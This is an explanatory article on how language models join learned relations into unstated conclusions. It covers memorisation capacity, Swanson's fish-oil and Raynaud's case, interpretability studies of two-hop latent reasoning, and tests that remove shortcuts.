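# How language models combine learned relations into conclusions that no training text states

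## What does it mean for a conclusion to be in no stored sentence?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on a sizeable part of everything people have published. The program answers questions, drafts essays and proves theorems, and some of its output appears nowhere in its training text. The explanation is partly technical, concerning what training leaves in the network, and partly logical, because a body of text can imply things that nobody has written down or noticed. A Chicago information scientist demonstrated the logical part in 1986 using only a library.

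### Training and use

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of real text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of two bits. An automatic procedure shifts each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this across trillions of tokens. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold everything the model has learned.

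Training has no separate step for learning facts. But suppose the training text includes a news report of Texas lawmakers meeting in Austin, a travel guide to "Austin, the state capital" and a quiz page on American geography. The network could reduce its prediction error by storing each passage separately, but storing the link between Texas and Austin once reduces the error on all three and on thousands of similar passages. This link is a learned relation, which is a regularity that the model has picked up from text and holds in its weights. A learned relation may be a fact, a rule of inference or a way of arguing, such as assuming the opposite of a claim and deriving a contradiction. A model combines learned relations when it uses two or more of them together to produce an output that none of them gives alone.

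Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. In a single pass, the network takes the text so far as input, performs a set number of operations and returns probabilities for the next token. In most current models the network is a transformer, a design that moves information between positions in a text. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model asked for 17 times 24 may give the answer at once, or it may first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. These written steps are called a chain of thought, and they matter because every later pass takes them as input.

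Developers usually follow the first round of training with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, one of several post-training techniques, adjusts the same weights on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as examples of good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the first round, whereas gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

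### How much text the weights can hold

Weights are not a store of sentences, most simply because they don't have enough room. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity directly. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so the models could only get better at predicting them by storing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

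One recent model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 or so tokens. Even very good compression of English needs a few bits per token. A model with a hundred times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would still have room for less than a tenth of it. The 3.6-bit figure comes from much smaller models, so this is a large extrapolation, and the constant is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test with random labels to another family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would leave even less room for the text. Storage again grew roughly in line with the number of parameters.

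What happens when the room runs out is more telling. On real text, Morris and colleagues' models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still larger datasets, memorisation of particular passages fell and the models began to learn general, reusable patterns. To separate the two, the researchers compared each trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. The memorised part of a passage x is approximately

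log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) / p_reference(x) ]

where p is the probability that each model gives to the passage. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model holds 40 bits about that particular sentence. If both give it the same probability, the formula returns zero, however well the trained model predicts it.

Models do memorise some text verbatim, such as famous speeches, prayers and software licences, which recur so often in training text that storing them whole is useful. Researchers have also recovered less famous passages by prompting models with the words that precede them. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can output the correct sum of two numbers without having seen that sum, so a match between output and training text does not prove that the model stored the text. An output that matches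 no training sentence may still restate a claim from the training text in different words.

### Four grades of novelty

A conclusion can therefore be new to different degrees, the lowest being a new wording of a stored claim. For example, the training text states that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, and the model writes that a kettle on a mountain boils before it reaches 100 degrees. That sentence may never have been written before even though the idea is already stored, so measures of textual overlap are a poor test of whether an idea is new.

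A new conclusion can follow from stored facts. A local history records that a village doctor died in 1871, and a foundry's ledger records that the foundry cast the village's only church bell in 1874. A reader needs both documents to conclude that the doctor never heard that bell, and neither one states it.

Combining methods or skills in a new way is a grade higher. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If they mark 20 and then catch 15, of which 10 are marked, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 fish. The same formula can estimate the number of errors in a manuscript that two proofreaders check independently. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 30 errors, of which the proofreaders have found 25. Ecologists already had the formula and publishers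 already used two proofreaders, but somebody had to notice that the second proofreader's list could be treated like the second catch.

The highest grade is a new concept that changes what people can infer afterwards. The physicist Berzanskis gives Newton as an example in *Was Einstein Just Autocomplete?*, an essay on whether language models can produce anything new. People knew that apples fell and planets moved. Newton supplied a single law that covered both and predicted motions nobody had yet observed. Berzanskis regards it as an open question whether a language model can do this on the scale of a scientific revolution.

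People rarely call a rewording an insight. They usually reserve the word for combining methods and forming new concepts, and extend it to a conclusion from known facts when that conclusion was hard to find and valuable. These categories overlap. For example, a long proof may consist entirely of valid steps from known results and still depend on someone noticing that a tool from one field fits a problem in another.

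### Stated and entailed

A set of statements entails a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the statements are. Entailed conclusions quickly outnumber stated ones. If 1,000 people are lined up by height and we write down only that each is taller than the next, we have 999 statements. Together they entail who is taller in all 499,500 possible pairs, and more than 498,000 of those comparisons are not written down. In mathematics, a page of axioms entails infinitely many theorems, including some that mathematicians needed centuries to find.

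In one technical sense, such conclusions contain no new information, because their premises already determine them. Berzanskis accepts that this is true of language models' output, because its ingredients are already in the weights, but argues that it matters little to readers who can absorb only a tiny part of the information that exists. The same is true of human deduction, so if this ruled out discovery by language models, it would also rule out discovery by mathematicians who work from axioms.

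A conclusion can be implicit in the public record without anyone knowing it. Marti Hearst argued in her 1999 paper *Untangling Text Data Mining* that a search engine discovers nothing when it finds the document a user wanted, because the document's author already knew what it contained. Discovery from text requires finding something that no author wrote.

The scientific literature can imply many conclusions that no paper states. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) observed in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that researchers cope with the growth of science by splitting into specialties small enough to follow. But the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the literature does, and few people read both specialties in any given pair. Swanson and Smalheiser argued that this results in a "combinatorial explosion of unnoticed and unintended logical connections".

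### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's Graduate Library School, had published the best-known example ten years earlier. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes spasm and shut off the blood. One set of medical articles described the blood and blood vessels of people with the condition. A separate set described what dietary fish oil does to blood and blood vessels. Swanson labelled fish oil A, the changes in the body B and Raynaud's C. The Raynaud's articles linked B to C, the fish oil articles linked A to B, and no printed source linked A to C.

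Swanson and Smalheiser give the link through blood viscosity, or thickness, as one of several examples. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a software tool for finding such connections, adds a link through the flexibility of red blood cells. *FORUM*, which describes a database of chemicals and diseases, adds another through prostaglandins, signalling molecules that act on platelets and vessel walls.

| Intermediate link (B) | In the fish oil literature | In the Raynaud's literature |
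|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity | Eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, can lower it | Some patients have abnormally thick blood |
| Red cell flexibility | Fish oil increases it | Some patients have stiffer red cells |
| Prostaglandins | Eicosapentaenoic acid raises production of PGI3 | Doctors treat the condition with PGI2, a close relative of PGI3 that widens blood vessels |

Swanson also checked the citations and found that neither literature cited the other and that no third article cited both together. This cannot show that nobody had thought of the idea, and Swanson and Smalheiser claim only that it was absent from print.

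The fish oil chain is weaker than the one in the line of people. "Taller than" always carries over from one pair to the next, but "fish oil changes B" and "B matters in Raynaud's" do not guarantee that fish oil helps. The effect might be too small, or something else might cancel it. Swanson and Smalheiser say that the aim was to point to a link that merited investigation, not to "prove" it. When people say that the two literatures implied the benefit, they mean that the literatures together gave good reason to test for it.

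In 1988 Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil for Raynaud's phenomenon. Swanson (1989) presented it as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to an information science journal. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes 32 patients who took either fish oil or olive oil capsules without knowing which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long an attack took to begin. In the fish oil group the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test at a later visit, compared with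 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies illnesses such as scleroderma, did not benefit. The links through blood viscosity and prostaglandins gave no reason to expect this difference. Showalter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary therapies for patients with systemic sclerosis*, suggest that scleroderma may have permanently altered those patients' blood vessels.

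Fish oil remains a plausible treatment for Raynaud's, supported by one encouraging trial of 32 people in Albany. Later retellings often overstate this evidence by saying that Swanson's hypothesis was confirmed. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled randomised trials, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, though most of the trials were of poor quality. Showalter and colleagues describe two other small trials, one favourable and one not, but these used a different fatty acid and so did not repeat the Albany experiment. The evidence for Swanson's claim about literature is stronger. By 1996 he and Smalheiser had seven such cases, and after their second, which connected magnesium deficiency with migraine, more than a dozen research groups reported results consistent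 with it.

Generating possible connections is a separate task from selecting the good ones. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's by accident and worked out a search method afterwards. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports an attempt to find the link automatically by ranking everything with an implied link to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms they shared. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and 1,512th under a more refined statistical measure. Swanson and Smalheiser's software produced lists of shared title words, which a person who knew the subject then had to judge. Berzanskis also distinguishes between generating ideas and selecting those that prove correct in discussing Einstein, who pursued some ideas that failed.

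Medical articles from before 1986 contain both halves of Swanson's argument but not the whole, so a language model trained only on those articles could not have learned the whole argument from any one of them. Today's training text includes the whole argument many times, in Swanson's papers and in the many accounts of them, so a current model that suggests fish oil for Raynaud's may simply be recalling it. A fair test of combination needs a conclusion that the training text implies but does not state, which requires testers to have some control over that text or some knowledge of what it contains.

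## How does a network join two relations in a single pass?

Researchers without access to a model's training text can still examine the network while it produces an answer. They give it an unfinished sentence such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and look for the step the sentence leaves out. A reader would go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Each step between related things is a hop, and Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two hops. A model that gives "Austin" as its next token has only a single pass to make both hops, with no chance to write "Texas" first. Researchers call making the hops internally latent reasoning. The model may instead have taken a shortcut, since many web pages mention Dallas and Austin together, and researchers cannot tell from the answer alone which route it took.

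### Running vectors and stored relations

A transformer represents each input token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Before the first layer, a vector encodes little more than its token's identity. Each layer calculates something from the vector and adds the result to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the vector as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to".

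Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. If h(t, ℓ) is the running vector at position t after layer ℓ, then

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + A(t, ℓ) + F(t, ℓ)

where A is what attention adds and F is what the feed-forward network adds. After the last layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus every addition along the way. The network rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

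p(token) = e^score(token) / (sum of e^score over all tokens)

so each extra point multiplies a token's odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Each layer's attention consists of many units called heads, which work in parallel. A head compares the vector at the current position with itself and the vectors at all earlier positions. It gives each of these vectors a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current vector. At the final "is" in the Dallas sentence, for example, a head could put most of its weight on the position of "Dallas" and copy any information about Texas that has accumulated there. Heads never use later positions, so a word's vector contains no information from the words that follow it.

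The feed-forward networks do much of the looking up. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they work like a memory made of keys and values. For an incoming vector x, the feed-forward network adds

F(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here the keys k and the values v are weights from training, and x·k measures how well the incoming vector x matches a key. In the simplest version, f turns negative matches into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a match of 3 adds three times the corresponding value and a match of −1 adds nothing. Suppose one key matches vectors that encode Dallas, and its value points in the direction that encodes Texas. The network then adds "Texas" whenever the incoming vector encodes Dallas. This key-value pair is a learned relation in its simplest form, but real networks spread a relation over many such pairs.

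Much of this lookup happens before the network has processed the question. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes earlier work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Early feed-forward layers look up many facts about the Colosseum at once and store them at its last token, before any information arrives about which fact the sentence requires.

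Researchers can find out what a half-finished vector contains by applying the network's final scoring step to it early, a method called the logit lens. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, "CAT" appears among the top tokens several layers before the network outputs it. A concept that researchers can recover this way is decodable at that layer, which means later layers could use it but does not prove that they do.

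### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Individual neurons in a network typically perform several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute network that approximately reproduces Haiku's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They grouped related features by hand and followed how each group strengthened others:

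1. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features for Texas.
2. Features for "capital" meanwhile activate a group that raises the scores of capital cities in general.
3. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together raise the score of Austin, partly through another group of features specific to that answer.

The tracing also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Haiku therefore had a shortcut available alongside the two-hop route.

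Because the tracing used a substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested the result on Haiku itself. Haiku normally gives Austin a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became inactive, while the "say a capital" group stayed almost as active as before. The most likely answers were then the capitals of other states, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" group and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

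Their most informative experiment replaced the middle concept. The researchers ran a matching sentence about Oakland and recorded which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones switched on. The prompt still contained "Dallas", but Haiku now gave Sacramento a probability of 97%. They repeated the swap with four other places.

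| Concept in place of Texas | Strength of the new features | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

When the researchers removed Texas and inserted another place, such as California, the answer changed to that place's capital. The second hop must therefore take the middle concept as its input, and it works for inputs that have nothing to do with Dallas. Decoding alone cannot provide this causal evidence. Texas might be decodable simply because Dallas is in Texas, while the answer comes from a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In that case, Austin would have remained the top answer after the swap.

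The places outside the United States needed a much stronger push, which takes the network further from its normal operation, so those rows are weaker evidence about what Haiku normally does. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to a later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, the original tracing left out how the network computes attention. The tracing can follow information about Texas to the end of the sentence, but it can't explain why attention moved it there.

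Swaps of this kind also work on a model that takes images as input. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers showed a model the Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital and the administrative division that contains it. Changing the model's internal representation of the country turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica", though the flag and question stayed the same. Across 40 such cases, changing the representation of the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing that of the capital as well gave better control.

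### Serial and parallel joining

In the Dallas circuit, the network joins relations serially, using the output of one lookup as the input to the next. The answer is g(f(x)), where f maps a city to its state and g maps a state to its capital. A network can also join relations in parallel, because every layer adds to the same running vector. Several cues each add to the scores of the possible answers, and the network produces the answer with the highest total, even if that answer doesn't score highest on any single cue.

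This example uses invented scores and assumes that "The Colosseum is in the country of" has only three possible answers.

| Source of the cue | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "country of" | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The Colosseum cue alone ranks Rome first and gives Italy a probability of 26%. The country cue alone ranks Spain first. Together, the two cues rank Italy first, at 58%. A second identical pair of cues would double the totals to 8 for Italy and 6 each for Rome and Spain, raising Italy's probability to 79%. Many weak hints can therefore together produce a confident answer.

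Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used direct logit attribution, which converts one layer's addition into token scores (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). They extended it to measure how much of each attention head's effect came from each part of the sentence. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads extracted facts about the Colosseum, while relation heads raised the scores of many countries whatever the subject was. Some heads did both, and feed-forward layers also raised the scores of many answers of the required type.

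Subject heads often extracted facts that were not needed to complete the sentence. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score of "basketball". This makes sense if the network relies on other cues to outweigh that head's contribution.

Addition has a limit, which two cousins can illustrate. Ana's mother is Carla and her aunt is Dora. Ben's mother is Dora and his aunt is Carla. Suppose that each child's name and each relation word gives a fixed number of points to Carla and to Dora. Let a, b, m and u be Carla's lead over Dora from the cues "Ana", "Ben", "mother" and "aunt". Answering all four questions correctly requires

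a + m > 0,  a + u < 0,  b + m < 0,  b + u > 0

The two conditions for Ana imply that m is greater than u, and the two for Ben imply the reverse, so no set of points can satisfy all four. The network needs a step in which what it extracts from the name depends on the relation, such as a feed-forward key that matches only when "Ana" and "mother" are both present.

The Dallas sentence is easier because a model could reach Austin through parallel cues alone. "Dallas" favours places in Texas, "capital" favours capitals, and Austin is both. The swap also matters because it shows that Haiku's answer depended on a separate Texas step. In the last stage of the same circuit, though, the Texas features and the "say a capital" features add together to make Austin more likely, so a single answer can involve both kinds of joining.

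Language models answer some two-hop questions with no sign of a middle step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, tasks that chain two functions. They analyzed only cases in which the 3-billion-parameter version answered both hops and the whole question correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite was clearly decodable in the middle layers. The director was not decodable at all when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of examples, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate item or almost none.

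The layout of the network's vectors largely predicted whether it used a middle step. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the representation of any input gives a result close to the representation of its answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of a middle step (r² = 0.65). The network can then go from film to year without going through the director. A second decoding method and an intervention experiment supported the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the first method just failed to detect the director. A model may therefore answer a two-hop question correctly, and each hop separately, without processing the question in two hops.

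### When the bridge arrives too late

Joining two relations serially takes up layers, because the network has to produce the bridge entity before it can look anything up about it, and each layer runs only once in a pass. Suppose a network finds John Lennon, the performer of "Imagine", at layer 14, but the weights linking Lennon to Yoko Ono are in layer 10. Both facts are in the network, but layer 10 has already run by the time the network finds Lennon.

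In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this as an explanation for why models fail two-hop questions even when they can answer each hop separately. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata and tested six open models with 32 to 80 layers. To reduce shortcuts, they removed any question that a model could answer with part of it missing. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also gave Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is".

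The researchers decoded vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a vector from the original question into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector encodes. When the 8-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Llama 3 answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, at the end of the phrase that identifies it, such as "the performer of Imagine". The answer first appeared at layer 13.5 on average, at the last token of the question. Across the six models, the researchers detected information passing between these two positions in 78% to 97% of the questions answered correctly, mostly in the middle layers.

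When the same model failed, both steps came later, at layer 11.9 for the bridge and layer 17.2 for the answer. This fits the explanation, but the bridge came later in failures in only four of the six models, and in one of those by just 0.2 layers. In the other two, it came slightly earlier.

In a stronger test, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a second run of the same question, so that the network could use its early layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position they chose. The model already had the necessary facts, and the new vector let it use them. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, and nobody using the method would know in advance which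 pair to choose.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined how this failure develops during training. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on two-hop questions that used 95% of those facts. The model learned the other 5% only as single facts. It eventually answered many new questions correctly when one of these facts was the first hop, but it stayed near chance when one was the second hop, however long training continued.

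The cause was that the upper layers had never learned to look up the held-back facts. For a single fact, the lower layers found the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only had to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, layer 5 contained the bridge instead, and the upper layers had to look up another fact about it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the held-back facts in the form of internal vectors, without adding any two-hop questions, performance improved substantially.

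They also tried a more general remedy, running the same four layers twice so that the bridge from the first run could go back into the layers that can look up facts about it. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second hop was a held-back fact and to 84% when both hops were. With ordinary-language questions from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. The model was small and the training artificial, but they could vary what the layers had learned and control exactly which facts the model had seen. The result also supports an important part of Biran and colleagues' account, because using the lower layers again fixed most of the failures. Written reasoning is another way for a model to reuse its layers, since each new token starts another pass.

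### Do the hops follow the order of the layers?

The explanations so far assume that the network finds the bridge in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order does not hold for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion), using MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. They analysed questions for which the model correctly answered both the whole question and every hop on its own. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became decodable.

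| Model and number of hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two hops, the bridge is decodable before the answer in both models, as Biran and colleagues found. With four hops in Llama 3, the answer is decodable before the first bridge. At the last token of these questions, the order is reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The answer could not come first if the network had to derive each item from the one before.

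Their alternative, which they call probabilistic recall and extraction, resembles parallel joining. The early feed-forward layers retrieve many possibly relevant items at once, with different strengths. Some retrieval builds up from layer to layer at one position, as in the serial account. But the words accumulated by the end of a question can also bring up a likely answer before the network has found the bridges. For instance, a question that passes through a country and ends by asking for its official language already favours a few widely spoken languages. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out and strengthens the relevant item. On this account, the step-by-step sequence in two-hop questions is only the most probable path, and a shortcut occurs when the early guess decides the answer. A model that has all the facts can still fail because it retrieves the later ones too weakly or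 because attention fails to extract the answer.

The evidence against the claim that every chain must proceed one hop per group of layers is stronger than the evidence that early guesses produce the answers. To test the effect of these guesses, Liu and colleagues replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers had more effect at the end of the question than at the subject, and the effect at the end grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing them at the end had much less effect than at the subject. Llama 3 is also the model with the clear inversion at four hops, so its early answer seems to be available without contributing much to the output.

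The averages for GPT-J show no inversion relative to the first bridge, but its four-hop figures come from only 42 questions, compared with 275 for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that decoding from early layers is noisy and can match the right name by accident. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained after they filtered their results to reduce this problem. They did not select questions with the partial-question test that Biran and colleagues used, so some answers may have been easy to guess. Both models are small, and Liu and colleagues call their account of early guesses a hypothesis.

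Arithmetic is a useful comparison because the rest of the question gives few hints about the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on chains of equations with meaningless variable names and random numbers. In one example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to give 3da − 79 without writing any steps. It must find that da is 81 before it can reach 164. In decoded values averaged over 500 examples, the starting numbers appeared in earlier layers and the answers in later ones. Serial order therefore appears in a much larger model when the task has several dependent steps and association offers little help. Both findings could be right if a network relies on early associations where they exist and works through the steps where they do not, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of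 question in the same model.

The same study found that a model can retrieve both facts and still answer wrongly. Brauer and colleagues asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, and put a row of meaningless dots before the answer to give the network more positions for computation. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, both atomic numbers were decodable at the dots' positions, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still decodable but the sum did not appear.

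## Can a model join facts it learned in separate places?

A model can retrieve two facts and still fail to combine them, and researchers first measured this failure using only the models' answers. In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues gave language models two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, and also tested each hop separately. Among the questions whose separate hops a model answers correctly, the compositionality gap is the share of full questions it gets wrong. If a model answers both hops correctly for 100 questions but only 60 of the full questions, its gap is 40%. The measure excludes questions for which the model lacks a fact, so it counts only failures to combine facts. The gap appeared in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

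The measure can understate these failures, because a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched an open collection of training text for documents that mentioned both the person and the answer in each of Press and colleagues' questions. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. A model could therefore have answered any of the capital questions from a remembered association between a person and a city.

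### Removing the shortcuts

One of Yang and colleagues' examples concerns the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But many web pages mention Johansson and the United States together, and "United States" is a fair guess for any question about an Olympic host. Their own test, SOCRATES, guards against both routes:

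1. They generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata, choosing pairs of facts that are well known separately but seldom combined in writing, such as a person's birth year and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature.
2. They removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions.
3. They tested each model again with the subject blanked out and dropped any question it still answered correctly.
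4. They dropped cases in which the model wrote out the bridge or listed several possible answers.

A model's latent composability is the share of questions it answers correctly, counting only those that have no known shortcut and for which it also answers both hops correctly. It equals one minus the compositionality gap measured on questions without known shortcuts. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, and two scored highest.

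| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. The low overall scores without written reasoning mostly reflect the mix of questions. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166. The filter removed most country questions because so many documents mention a person or university alongside facts about its country. Neither 8% nor 80% is therefore a general rate for two-hop reasoning. On a matching set of questions without this filtering, the models' average score was about three times as high.

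Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. They also decoded the internal vectors of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, so some failures with years may occur at the first hop.

Companies seldom publish their training text, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a stand-in for what most of these models saw. OLMo 7B is an exception because its training record is fully public. Yang and colleagues examined 557 saved versions of it and found 110 questions for which it had learned both hops and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, although no training sequence contained both the subject and the answer. In 12 of those cases, it learned the two separate facts before it began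 answering the combined question. Even a fairly small model can therefore join facts from separate places without special training, but this one seldom did.

### Joining invented facts

Researchers can avoid searching billions of documents by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on these facts, wording each fact in 30 ways and putting the two facts of each chain in separate documents. For 450 chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written steps, to teach them the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

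The researchers then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. With a chain of thought, the models answered many such questions about the 243 chains correctly. Without a chain of thought, all four models, including GPT-4o, performed at chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the loss on the correct answers. It was about the same as the loss on answers picked at random from other questions, so these models had not become even slightly more likely to give the right city.

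Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the problem described in the previous section, that the model identifies the bridge too late. They trained the first-hop facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second-hop facts into higher ones, so that the network could look them up in the right order. The model still failed. They also point out that if facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order anyway, so if layer order were the only obstacle, accuracy would be about 50% rather than at chance. They also tried training the network to represent the bridge internally whenever it read a two-hop question. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

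Putting both facts in the same training document raised accuracy above chance. This is weak evidence that the model combined the facts, because "Russ" and "Showing" then occur together and the model can learn a direct link between them. Llama 3 also succeeded on some questions when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated chains. Attention can then draw on both facts directly, so the network does not have to look up either one in its weights.

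The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. They built 17 sets of about 20 such facts, on subjects such as programming languages and countries of birth. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the questions that required both, without writing out any intermediate steps. No document connects Nadia with the creator of Scala, so Llama 3 must have joined facts it had learned separately. It did so for roughly three in ten of the questions where it probably knew both facts.

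### Practice at combining

One difference between a fact that a model learned in pretraining and a newly invented one is that the model has probably met the older fact in texts that depend on it without stating it. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether this exposure matters. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained small models from scratch on the biographies.

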